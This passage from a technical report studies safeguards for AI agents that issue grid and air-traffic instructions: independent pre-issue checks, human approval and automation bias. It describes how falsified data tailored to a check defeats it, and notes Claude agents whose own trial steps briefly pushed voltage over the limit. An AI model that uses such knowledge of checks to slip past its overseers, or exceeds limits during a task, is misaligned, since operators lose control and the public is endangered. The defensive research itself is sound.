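In effect, the last simulation tests whether the clearance is a fail-safe instruction. The whole sector also has to be simulated again after every change, because moving one aircraft away from a second may bring it close to a third. Mallard has so far had only preliminary tests in simplified scenarios. Its simulations are part of the agent's own planning, so an organisation would have to run them in a separate program that the agent could not alter for them to count as a pre-issue check in the sense used here.

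### When the checker reads the agent's data

Even a perfect twin will approve a dangerous order if it reads the same false measurements as the agent, which is a common-cause failure.

Xia's *Agreement Is Not Assurance* measures how much damage this can do, using the simulated 123-node distribution network described earlier. A "true" grid, hidden from the agent and the checkers, determines what happens. The network company sees only its own records and an estimate of the grid's state, which a program calculates from a few company sensors, load forecasts and data that the solar installations report.

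In each of 1,654 cases, a group of two to five installations asks to export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. About half of the requests would push the highest voltage just over the legal maximum, 105 per cent of nominal. The rest are safe but would bring it within 1 per cent of that limit. The test is deliberately hard, and the percentages do not apply to ordinary requests far from the limit.

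The ordinary check combined a network twin with a statistical test for bad measurements. With correct data, it approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests and rejected 3 per cent of safe ones. When an attacker falsified the data from the solar installations, it approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests, because the false data matched the company's other data closely enough to pass the statistical test.

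Asking the installations for their voltages a second time hardly helped, because the attacker controlled those replies too. A check that compared the second replies with the estimate still approved 94 per cent of unsafe requests.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, found a similar pattern in a different setting. Their simulated agents proposed changes to computer systems, such as restarting a job or altering a database, and two small language models both had to approve a change before it went ahead. Two different models approved 62.9 per cent of unsafe changes when they read data from the same source, but 22.9 per cent when one of them read an independent copy. On average, using separate sources reduced unsafe approvals by 40.9 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for using different models.

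Part of the improvement came from the models rejecting more changes overall, including safe ones. When the first model switched to the independent copy, the share of safe changes it rejected rose from 12.1 to 26.5 per cent, and the second model's share rose from 31.4 to 62.8 per cent. A separate source also showed no advantage in another test, on questions about financial documents. Even so, the two studies together give good reason to spend money on a second source of data before a second AI model.

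### A voltage check worked by hand

Xia's remedy relies on independent evidence, meaning measurements or records that do not come from the sources the agent used. Here it comes from customers' smart meters, which report to the company through a separate system. The check takes the actual reading at a meter, adds the rise that the twin predicts there, and compares the sum with the limit:

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ maximum voltage + tolerance

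The tolerance was zero in the main experiments. On a 240-volt supply, the maximum is 105 per cent, or 252 volts. In this invented example, there is a request for a group of solar installations to export more power, and false data have made the voltage at meter A look 1.7 volts lower than it is.

| Meter | Estimated voltage | Predicted rise | Ordinary check | Actual reading | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
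| A | 246.8 | 4.0 | 250.8 | 248.5 | **252.5** |
| B | 248.0 | 3.0 | 251.0 | 247.9 | 250.9 |
| C | 250.0 | 1.2 | 251.2 | 250.1 | 251.3 |
| D | 250.6 | 0.3 | 250.9 | 250.5 | 250.8 |

The ordinary check adds the predicted rise to the estimated voltage. Its highest result is 251.2 volts, so it approves the request. The independent check finds 252.5 volts at meter A, so it rejects the request.

#### Which meters to read

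Suppose the company has time to read only two meters. If it chooses those with the highest predicted voltage, it reads C and B. Both pass, and the check approves the unsafe request, because the false data have moved meter A to the bottom of the list. If the company instead chooses the meters with the largest predicted rise, it reads A and B and finds the problem. The rise depends mostly on the request and the network records, which are harder to influence through false measurements. In Xia's tests with four meters, choosing by predicted voltage raised unsafe approvals from 3.2 to 15 per cent.

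The checker must choose the meters, not the agent, which may read the wrong ones, as Sonnet did in the tests described earlier.

#### What to do with the readings

Feeding the new readings into the program that estimates the state of the grid worked less well than the direct calculation. More data should improve the estimate, but in this case the false data outweighed the new readings. Xia gave both methods the same four meters and adjusted them to reject about the same share of safe requests. The estimate with the new readings approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests, and the direct calculation approved 8 per cent. Comparing the readings with the estimate, without feeding them into it, approved 58 per cent, because small discrepancies looked like ordinary meter error.

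The improved estimate did much better when the program gave all the solar data very little weight, approving about 10 per cent. But to do this, the company must know in advance which source to distrust. The direct calculation is also easier to audit, since anyone can repeat the addition for meter A on paper.

#### Trying a small part first

The calculation still relies on the twin's predicted rise, which depends on the company's records. If the records are wrong, the company can release part of the request and measure what happens.

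Suppose in another street the meter reads 247 volts and the twin predicts that the full request will add 4 volts, bringing it to 251. The company releases half the request and expects a rise of 2 volts, but the meter shows a rise of 3. If the full request also raises the voltage by one and a half times the prediction, the voltage will reach 253. The company stops and investigates its records.

The trial step must be large enough to measure. A smart meter in the study has a constant error of about 0.3 per cent, which cancels when the company subtracts one reading from another. Each reading also has a random error of about 0.1 per cent, which leaves a typical error of 0.34 volts in the difference on a 240-volt supply. The half step revealed a discrepancy of 1 volt, about three times that error. A quarter step would have revealed only half a volt, which the company could easily mistake for noise.

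The step must also be small enough to be safe. Xia's program takes a half step only if the voltage would stay safely below the limit even if it rose 50 per cent more than predicted. Otherwise it takes a quarter step. The method suits solar exports and generation changes, which a company can divide and reverse. It does not suit opening a breaker or sending an aircraft up through another's level, because neither can be tried in part.

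### Unsafe approvals against false rejections

Every check approves some unsafe requests and refuses some safe ones, and making it stricter usually reduces the first error but increases the second. The table compares unsafe approvals when the solar data are false with the false-rejection rate, which is the share of safe requests that the check refuses when the data are correct.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved, per cent | Safe requests rejected, per cent |
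|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 95 | 3 |
| Ordinary check with a 0.5 per cent margin | 71 | 51 |
| Ordinary check with a 1 per cent margin | 22 | 100 |
| Calculation from new readings of the same solar installations | 82 | 18 |
| Comparison of four independent meters with the estimate | 58 | 4 |
| Calculation from four independent meters | 3 | 21 |
| The same calculation plus a trial step | 3 | 22 |

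The independent check stopped far more unsafe requests than safety margins did, and rejected fewer safe ones. It approved 3.1 per cent of unsafe requests (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 7.3 per cent). A safety margin of 1 per cent rejected every safe request in the test, and an attacker who knows the margin can make requests that fall just inside it.

Most false rejections come from meter error. The constant and random errors together make a typical reading wrong by about 0.76 volts. As a result, the check will wrongly refuse about one in four requests that would bring the true voltage at a meter to 251.5 volts, half a volt below the limit, and wrongly approve about one in four that would bring it to 252.5 volts.

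Reading a second meter where the voltage is just as high lowers the chance of approving an unsafe request from about 25 to 6.5 per cent, because both readings would have to be too low. But a safe request now has to pass on both meters, so the chance of wrongly refusing it rises from about 25 to 45 per cent. Xia found the same trade-off. When the number of meters rose from one to sixteen, the share of unsafe requests approved by the check including the trial step fell from 19 to 0.2 per cent, while the share of safe requests it rejected rose from 11 to 37 per cent.

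When Xia cut the meters' constant error from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, unsafe approvals by the direct calculation fell from 4.0 to 1.4 per cent and false rejections from 36 to 9 per cent. A company that finds its check too strict may therefore do better to buy more accurate meters than to loosen the rule.

False rejections would be much rarer in everyday use. Without the trial step, the calculation refused 56 per cent of safe requests within 0.25 per cent of the limit, but only 1 per cent of those between 0.75 and 1 per cent away. If a company receives 400 safe requests a day and 20 are as close to the limit as those in the study, a false-rejection rate of 22 per cent would mean about four or five unnecessary referrals to a person each day. The company can use the ordinary check for the other 380 and use the meter readings only for the close cases. It should not rely on the estimated voltage alone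 to decide which cases are close, since false data could make a close case look well within the limit.

The value of the stricter check also depends on what a mistake would do. Under the grading scheme described earlier, a voltage that is briefly too high has the lowest severity, so a company might accept more unsafe approvals to keep solar power flowing. For an order that could overload a major line, the company should accept many more refusals.

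#### Where the independent check fails

An attacker who knows how the check works can get far more than 3 per cent of unsafe requests approved. When Xia let the simulated attacker tailor the false data to each check, the independent check approved 87 per cent of unsafe requests, and the improved estimate with the same four meters approved 78 per cent. The independent check's meter readings were still correct, but the false data had distorted the predicted rise, which the twin calculated from the output that the installations reported. When Xia changed the twin to start from the limits that the company had set for the installations, the independent check approved 20 per cent.

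One approval in five is a poor result for a safety check, although few of these requests would have done serious harm. The check approved 1.7 per cent of those that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5 per cent. The simulated attacker had a limited set of methods, so a more inventive one might succeed more often. A designer should trace every input to the check, including the inputs to its predictions, and find out who can change each one.

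Honest mistakes in the records caused trouble as well.

| Error in the company's records | Ordinary check: unsafe requests approved, per cent | Independent check with trial step: unsafe requests approved, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Solar installation listed on the wrong phase | 42 | 12 |
| Wrong electrical resistance and reactance for a line | 24 | 10 |
| Automatic voltage control switched off but listed as on | 12 | 3 |
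| Wrong setting for a voltage regulator | 14 | 1 |

Distribution networks carry power on three separate conductors, called phases, and the company's records often list the wrong phase for a house. The twin then predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor. Smart meter readings are independent of the solar data, but they do not fully correct this error because the company uses the same faulty records to assign each meter to a phase. With phase errors present, the check also rejected 30 per cent of safe requests. Those refusals are still useful because they bring faulty records to someone's attention.

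Both this study and TwinGridShield are simulations by a single author. Each tests one network at isolated moments, and no utility has reported similar figures from a live grid. The size of the gap between 95 and 3 per cent depends heavily on how Xia set up the false data and the near-limit requests. The direction of the result is easier to trust, because no calculation can detect an error when all the inputs to that calculation look normal.

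### Tests with language-model agents

In Xia's tests with three Claude models, described earlier, false solar data alone did not cause the models to commit a violation. A simple script that relied on the estimate approved every unsafe request in the same conditions.

On safe requests with correct data, the models were cautious and released only 68 to 76 per cent of the power requested, mostly because they approved requests in part. The trusting script, backed by the independent check, released 96 per cent. Even with the check, 3 to 7 per cent of the script's unsafe requests under false data ended in a violation, compared with none for the models when nobody had planted a misleading note. A company could reasonably prefer either combination, depending on how much it values the extra solar power.

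The models also made a mistake that the script could not make. In 7 of the 1,027 runs in which they chose to run trial steps of their own, a trial step pushed the voltage over the limit, by at most 0.07 per cent. Trial steps are instructions to real equipment, so they need to be checked like any other instruction.

The independent check removed seven violations from the models' decisions across all the tests and added none. It missed one of 69 unsafe requests when phases were wrong. But as reported earlier, making a checker compulsory did not reduce violations among agents that already used it, because the remaining errors were mostly the checker's own. Nearly all of them involved wrong phase records. Of the settings the checker approved, 44 of 135 were unsafe after a quarter-size trial step, compared with 1 of 119 after a half-size step. Accepting only half-size trials, and referring a request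 to a person when there is no room for a half-size trial, would probably prevent more violations but lead to more refusals.

### Independent evidence for other instructions

Each type of instruction needs its own second source, because smart meters are no use to an air traffic controller and provide little information about a transmission line. Most second sources still have something in common with the first. These examples are suggestions that no study has tested.

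| Instruction | What the agent and an ordinary check read | Independent evidence | What they may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a station by 40 megawatts | Line flow from the control centre's sensors, rating from the asset database | Current at the far end of the line, conductor temperature | The communications network |
| Re-energise a repaired line | Work orders and maintenance notes | A call to the crew leader, who confirms that everyone is clear | A wrong line number on the work order |
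| Clear an aircraft to climb | The position that the aircraft calculates by satellite and broadcasts | Radar, which measures its position from the ground | Altitude, because radar displays usually show the figure that the aircraft sends |

A designer can test a proposed second source by imagining that one database, supplier or network connection is wrong and asking which readings would change. If both readings would change, the second offers no protection against that fault. In Xia's study, the company's list of phases failed this test even though the meters belonged to a separate system.

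Independent evidence can also take too long to arrive. The voltage check takes a fraction of a millisecond to compute, but getting smart meter readings on demand takes minutes. That delay is acceptable for a solar export that can wait, but too long for a clearance. In urgent cases, the second source has to report continuously so that a recent reading is available when the agent makes its proposal.

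### Retries and delays

An agent that receives a list of broken limits will usually revise its order and try again. Rojas and colleagues recommend allowing a limited number of retries, after which the software reports that it has failed. Restricting retries matters for safety as well as speed. If a check misses 3 per cent of unsafe orders, and an agent submits ten different unsafe versions of one order, the chance that at least one gets through is about 26 per cent, assuming the check's misses are independent. The release program should count the refusals for each problem and refer the problem to a person after two or three.

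A correct check can also go out of date before the order is issued. Zheng and colleagues tested this with real database software by having a second program change the data just after the check. No check made beforehand prevented the resulting errors, even with independent evidence. Testing all the conditions inside the same database operation that made the intended change produced no unsafe results in 216 trials, because the database allows no other changes during that operation.

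Nobody can freeze a power grid in this way, so the best substitute is to run the check twice, once before a person sees the order and again immediately before it goes out. In the earlier example, the 40-megawatt order would bring the second line to 170 megawatts, 10 below its rating. If the flow on that line grows by 2 megawatts a minute while the approver takes her 7 minutes, the order would now bring it to 184, 4 above its rating. The second check should then refuse the order, even though the approval is still valid at 14:09.

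## Having a person approve the agent's proposals

The 40-megawatt order has passed the pre-issue check and appears on the screen of the dispatcher on duty, who has up to 7 minutes to approve or refuse it. She may have information that the software never received, such as a crew's report this morning of a hot joint on the second line, and so catch an error that it missed. But experiments show that people often approve faulty machine proposals and feel confident doing so. An organisation that relies on approval has to find out how often its own approvers make this mistake.

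### What an approver needs

Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the approver would probably reject a bad proposal. She must understand the proposal, see evidence not selected by the agent, and have time to examine both. She must also have the authority to refuse without being penalized. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

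Approval screens often show a command without its effect, which makes the proposal hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which AI agents mishandled computer files, and found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. In a control room, "Execute ticket 4471" has the same problem. A dispatcher can better judge a prompt that includes the effect, such as "Open the northern line, after which the southern line will carry 360 of its permitted 400 amperes."

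The evidence an agent selects tends to repeat the agent's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had people supervise an agent that was ordering a pizza online. The agent's log recorded three items added to the cart, and one participant believed it, although the cart shown beside the log held only two. For the 40-megawatt order, the approver's screen should therefore put independent evidence, such as the current at the far end of the line, above the agent's summary.

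The authority to refuse a proposal is of little use to a dispatcher if refusing leaves an overloaded line and no other remedy, so the screen should offer the prepared alternatives described earlier. Penalties for refusing can also be informal. If a manager asks dispatchers to explain every refusal but never an approval, they will soon notice that approving causes less trouble. The manager could instead ask them to explain a random selection of approvals and refusals.

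### How often people catch a machine's errors

Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because a computer does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the computer is doing it properly. An operator cannot repeat the computer's reasoning in real time if it decides faster and from more data than she can handle, so she can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises a second irony, the operator's loss of practice, which also worried the Maastricht centre.

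Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They distinguished errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice. Approving an unsafe order is an error of commission. They found automation bias in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Complacency, a related failure to monitor the machine, appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they normally do in a control room.

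#### Controllers and grid operators

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers on simulated traffic, with and without software that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The controllers performed better with the software when it was reliable. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

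In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested a neural network that recommends remedies for equipment failures on the power grid. One expert dealt with seven simulated failures, each with and without the recommendations, in a replica control room at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

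In four of the seven cases, the participant took longer with the recommendations than on the first attempt without them. One of these took about 15 minutes instead of 8, although the solution disturbed the grid half as much. The participant reported that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem unaided, partly because the software identified places by number, while operators know them by name. The software also too often recommended disconnecting customers, which the participant found a way to avoid every time.

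In a pilot study with one participant, an expert rejected bad advice, but doing so took time that a real emergency might not allow. The study cannot establish how operators in general behave.

#### People who approve the actions of AI agents

The largest test so far comes from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code. The agent asks permission before it runs a command. Once in each session, the experimenters changed the text of a permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

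Anthropic's automatic classifier, a separate AI check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total to 943. This is another example of shared misses, because the commands the classifier missed were also the ones that people found hardest to recognise.

The company published these figures to justify replacing permission requests with its classifier, and it does not report how many safe commands each side wrongly refused. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing at stake for them. A certified dispatcher who is accountable for her orders should do better, but the 13.6 per cent result is a reason to measure her performance rather than assume a figure such as 80 or 90 per cent.

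Errors that pass the available tests are especially hard to catch. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken, or defective in a way the tests did not detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the undetected defects while remaining highly confident, either because they ran only general checks or because they misread evidence of the defect. An unsafe order that has passed the pre-issue check is the same kind of defect, and a large green "PASSED" beside it may make the dispatcher less careful. The screen should show what the check tested and what it did not, for instance that it calculated line flows but not voltages.

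### Showing consequences and explanations

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters what the approver sees on the screen. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, but the file contains the raw invoices, which a person who sees only this last request cannot know.

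Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four screens. Half of the proposals were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe proposals approved, per cent | Safe proposals refused, per cent | Median time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0 | 8.3 | 16.3 |
| The exact action | 43.3 | 10.0 | 23.4 |
| The exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5 | 12.5 | 38.6 |
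| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the relevant log entries | 24.2 | 14.2 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last screen did better than the full log by 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the difference may be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe proposals. They also did not experience the boredom of real approval work, in which hundreds of safe proposals come between unsafe ones.

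A dispatcher's screen can follow the same pattern by showing the exact order, the authority limit that applies, and one sentence giving the combined effect of this order and earlier ones, such as "With the two orders issued since 13:30, this brings the change at Station A to 14 of the permitted 15 megawatts." The release program should generate this sentence from its own records, because *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that even experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do.

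Explanations of the agent's reasoning have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the display of an agent's steps and tested it on 12 people. The participants found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. In the researchers' tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent's process looked reasonable.

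#### How controllers judge an agent's explanations

Project Bluebird has studied agents' explanations with air traffic controllers. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), the controllers commented aloud as they watched two agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one clearance at a time. The other, Falcon, calculates plans for many aircraft together. For any chosen aircraft, the display highlighted the other traffic that constrained it. For Falcon, the display also showed the planned routes.

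The highlighting helped the controllers find specific faults. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it at 12 knots. At that speed the gap shrinks by only 1 mile every 5 minutes, and the controllers dismissed the risk as "basically nothing". They were also baffled that Hawk kept steering flight AKK8 when the aircraft could have resumed its own navigation. Falcon's complete plans gave them more information but were harder to interpret.

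This kind of explanation uses the controllers' own terms, so they could compare it with what a competent colleague would do. It made them trust the agents less when the control was poor, as a useful explanation should. But the findings are preliminary, because the paper does not give the number of controllers, and they watched the agents without having to approve or refuse clearances against a deadline. It is unknown whether the display would help them stop an unsafe clearance in ten seconds.

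### How many proposals one person can review

An approver who can handle 60 proposals an hour on average will not keep up comfortably with 54. Proposals arrive irregularly and some take longer to review, so a queue forms whenever several come together. If arrivals and review times are both random and the approver takes proposals in order, the mean delay from arrival to decision, including the review itself, is

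1 ÷ (reviews possible per hour − proposals arriving per hour)

At 40 proposals an hour, this is one twentieth of an hour, or 3 minutes. At 54, it is one sixth of an hour, or 10 minutes. The same model gives the share of proposals that wait longer than a given time. The last column of the table shows this share for the 7-minute limit for the 40-megawatt order.

| Proposals per hour | Share of her time spent on reviews, per cent | Mean delay, minutes | Decisions later than 7 minutes, per cent |
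|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 40 | 67 | 3 | 10 |
| 50 | 83 | 6 | 31 |
| 54 | 90 | 10 | 50 |

If the mean delay is 3 minutes and the deadline is 7 minutes, one order in ten would come too late. To keep late decisions near 1 per cent, the organisation has to limit the reviewer to about 20 proposals an hour, a third of what she could theoretically handle, and this assumes she has no other duties. A one-minute review is too slow for an air traffic clearance, even without a queue.

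If 5 of the 54 hourly proposals are urgent and go to the front of the queue, their mean delay falls from 10 minutes to about 2, while the mean delay for the other 49 rises to about 11. The release program should order the queue by physical deadline, so that the agent cannot speed up a proposal by calling it urgent.

The approver can also shorten the queue by reading less. If she cuts her average review from 60 seconds to 30, the mean delay at 54 proposals an hour drops from 10 minutes to 55 seconds. A manager who sees only the delays will think the approval step has improved. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported that how closely they monitor an agent depends on time and fatigue as well as risk and trust.

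### When unsafe proposals are rare

Suppose 1 proposal in 500 is unsafe, and the approver catches 80 per cent of unsafe proposals and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of safe ones. That would be very good performance compared with the experiments above. Out of 10,000 proposals, the approver would produce the following results.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 16 | 4 | 20 |
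| Safe | 200 | 9,780 | 9,980 |
| Total | 216 | 9,784 | 10,000 |

The dispatcher approves four unsafe proposals, and only 16 of her 216 refusals (about 7 per cent) are justified. She and her colleagues will learn from experience that the agent is usually right when she disagrees with it. She may then start to approve proposals she doubts, including unsafe ones.

Someone who approves every proposal makes the correct decision 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with only 98 per cent for the careful approver. An organisation that rewards people for their share of correct decisions therefore rewards them for not checking. It has to count wrongful refusals and unsafe approvals separately and assign a cost to each. If a wrongful refusal costs 100 pounds in extra generation and an unsafe order costs a million pounds on average, the careful approver's 200 wrongful refusals cost 20,000 pounds, while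 stopping 16 unsafe orders prevents 16 million pounds of damage.

A better pre-issue check makes the approver's job harder. If the check improves until only 1 in 5,000 of the proposals that reach her is unsafe, fewer than 1 in 100 of her refusals will be justified, even if her skill stays the same. The remaining errors will probably also be harder to spot. The organisation should still improve the check because doing so reduces total harm, but it should then expect the approver to add less protection.

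### Whether a weak approval step does harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. In his view, the requirement makes matters worse because it gives a false sense of security, legitimises the use of flawed algorithms, and lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility to the human overseers.

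His argument applies easily to a control room. A company may know that its agent proposes too many unsafe orders to run unsupervised, but reassure the regulator that a dispatcher approves every order. That reassurance is mostly sound if the dispatcher catches 80 per cent of 20 unsafe orders, but if she catches only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, about 17 of them go out with her approval.

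Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that people can oversee it in the way proposed, before the agency uses it. This evidence would then go through public review. A legal duty to provide human oversight does not by itself show that either condition is met.

Others reply that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four conditions: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and suitable intentions. Johann Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers can be incompetent or badly motivated, and wants institutions to supervise them as well as the AI. Gaube and colleagues, including Laux, judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity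 of harm. They recommend that developers and compliance staff also examine patterns over days or weeks, so that safety does not depend on one person looking at one output.

These replies accept much of Green's case, since none of them treats a person's mere presence as a safeguard, but they express more confidence than he does that good design can make oversight effective. That confidence is reasonable for instructions such as the 40-megawatt order if the organisation has measured its approvers' performance. Until it has, the safety case should rely on the pre-issue check and the authority limits, and treat anything the approver catches as extra protection.

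### Remedies and their evidence

#### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

A dispatcher who chooses a remedy before she sees the agent's proposal can compare the two. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested related designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Designs that forced people to think reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an organisation should expect complaints.

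The drawback is the time this takes. Without advice, the participant in the study by Wenskovitch and colleagues took about 5 to 10 minutes on the first attempt at each failure, which would use up most or all of the 7 minutes available for the 40-megawatt order. The dispatcher could instead estimate one important number, such as the resulting flow on the second line, before seeing the agent's figure. No study cited here has tested this shorter version. For a line repair planned days ahead, a colleague has time to work out the whole ticket independently.

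#### Approving classes of instruction

People might pay more attention to each approval request if they received fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people without a software background. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. The second group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The third group relied on a model that approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant.

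Participants who set standing rules saw an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for those who reviewed each action, but they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they decided little in advance. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group without rules. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

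The result is evidence against vague classes of instruction more than against classifying instructions at all. An entry in the authority limits like the one for Station A makes clear what the agent may do, and an engineer writes it after studying the consequences. A control room should decide firmly which types of instruction need no approval and which the agent may never issue. Reducing the number of requests does not by itself make people review the remaining ones more carefully.

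People may also review whole plans better than single steps. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of requests to run individual commands. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect taste, since there are several good ways to write a program. Still, a dispatcher who approves the agent's switching plan for the afternoon can consider how the steps fit together, which is difficult if 30 steps arrive one by one. She has to approve the plan again if it changes.

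#### Reviewing a sample

Thoroughly reviewing one proposal in ten takes far less time than looking quickly at all of them, but most errors get through. In the example with 20 unsafe proposals in 10,000, a random tenth would contain 2 on average, so an approver who catches 80 per cent would stop an average of 1.6 of the 20. The sample would have a 12 per cent chance of containing none. Random sampling therefore suits low-severity instructions, where its main use is to estimate how often the agent goes wrong.

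#### Two approvers for the gravest instructions

If two people each miss 20 per cent of unsafe proposals and their misses are independent, only 4 per cent get past both. If half of the misses have a shared cause, such as the same misleading screen, 11 per cent get past both, by the formula given earlier for two checkers. Adding the second person also raises wrongful refusals from 2 to about 4 per cent, if either person can refuse and their mistakes are independent.

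Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams, which suggests that two approvers often miss the same errors. The second approver should therefore work from different evidence and decide without seeing the first one's answer. For example, a dispatcher could check the calculated flows for a line repair while the field crew leader checks the ticket against the equipment on site. When the deadline is short, both should review at the same time, because consecutive reviews take twice as long. Since staff are scarce, operators should require two approvers only for instructions that could kill someone, such as re-energising a line after repair.

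#### Planting faulty proposals

An organisation can measure how well its approvers detect errors by planting proposals that it knows are unsafe. Anthropic's experiment did this once per session. In a control room, the test program would insert, say, one planted proposal for every hundred real ones, made to look like the agent's ordinary work. The release program must block a planted proposal even if the dispatcher approves it. The screen should reveal the test as soon as she decides, so that she does not base her next decision on a false picture of the grid. The test program should plant nothing during an emergency.

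The sample of planted faults has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the share dispatchers catch. If they catch 16 of 20, their true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. At one planted fault per hundred proposals, planting 100 faults takes 10,000 proposals, so a small control room would have to pool the results of all its dispatchers.

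Planting faults also raises the share of refusals that are justified. With 100 planted faults added to the earlier 10,000 proposals, the dispatchers would catch 80 of them as well as 16 real ones. Of 296 refusals, 96 would be justified, or about a third, compared with 7 per cent without planting. This could plausibly keep people more alert over months, but the studies here did not test it.

Planting only obvious errors, such as an order to double a station's output, would overstate how well dispatchers catch faults. The planted errors should include some that pass the pre-issue check, such as an order based on an outdated line rating when the correct one is visible elsewhere on the screen. Managers should use the results to change the screen or the workload. They should keep the results out of staff appraisals, or dispatchers will concentrate on spotting tests.

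### Signs of a failing approval step

A high approval rate is weak evidence that people are approving without reading. Anthropic takes its users' approval of 97 per cent of permission requests as a sign that many click without reading, but the careful approver in the calculation above approves 97.8 per cent because almost everything she sees is safe. The share of planted faults she catches distinguishes her from someone who approves by reflex. The clearest sign of reflexive approval is a catch rate that falls over the months or between the beginning and end of a shift.

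An organization can detect some signs of careless review without planting faults in the agent's proposals. Review times should vary with difficulty, so a dispatcher who spends 20 seconds on a ticket with five steps and 20 seconds on one with forty is probably not reading either. If the agent's proposals are similar all day but she refuses half as many in the busiest hours, she is approving proposals under time pressure that she would otherwise refuse. Reasons for approval that repeat the agent's summary word for word suggest that nobody looked at the independent evidence.

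People also avoid being asked for approval. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code start with permission requests switched off. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Some users relied on it because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. The control-room equivalent would be dispatchers approving proposals in batches, or asking for a standing exemption whenever the agent sends a lot of them.

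When any of these signs appears, the organisation should cut the number of proposals per approver, improve the evidence on the screen, or narrow what the agent may propose. Reminding approvers to be careful is easier, but research on automation bias gives little reason to expect it to work. If the catch rate for planted faults stays below the figure assumed in the safety case after these changes, the organisation should suspend the agent's authority for the instruction types that depend on approval and have dispatchers plan those instructions themselves.

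## How the recipient verifies a machine's instruction

At 14:05 the dispatcher approves the 40-megawatt order, and the release program sends it to the power station. The plant operator who receives it is the last person who can stop it. She knows less than the dispatcher about the grid but more about her own plant. She needs to answer four questions separately, because a good answer to one proves nothing about the others.

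| Question | An error it should catch | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message authentic? | An intruder sent it | A digital signature, or a call to a number she already has |
| Did I receive it correctly? | She hears 150 megawatts instead of 160 | Readback, her repetition of the order |
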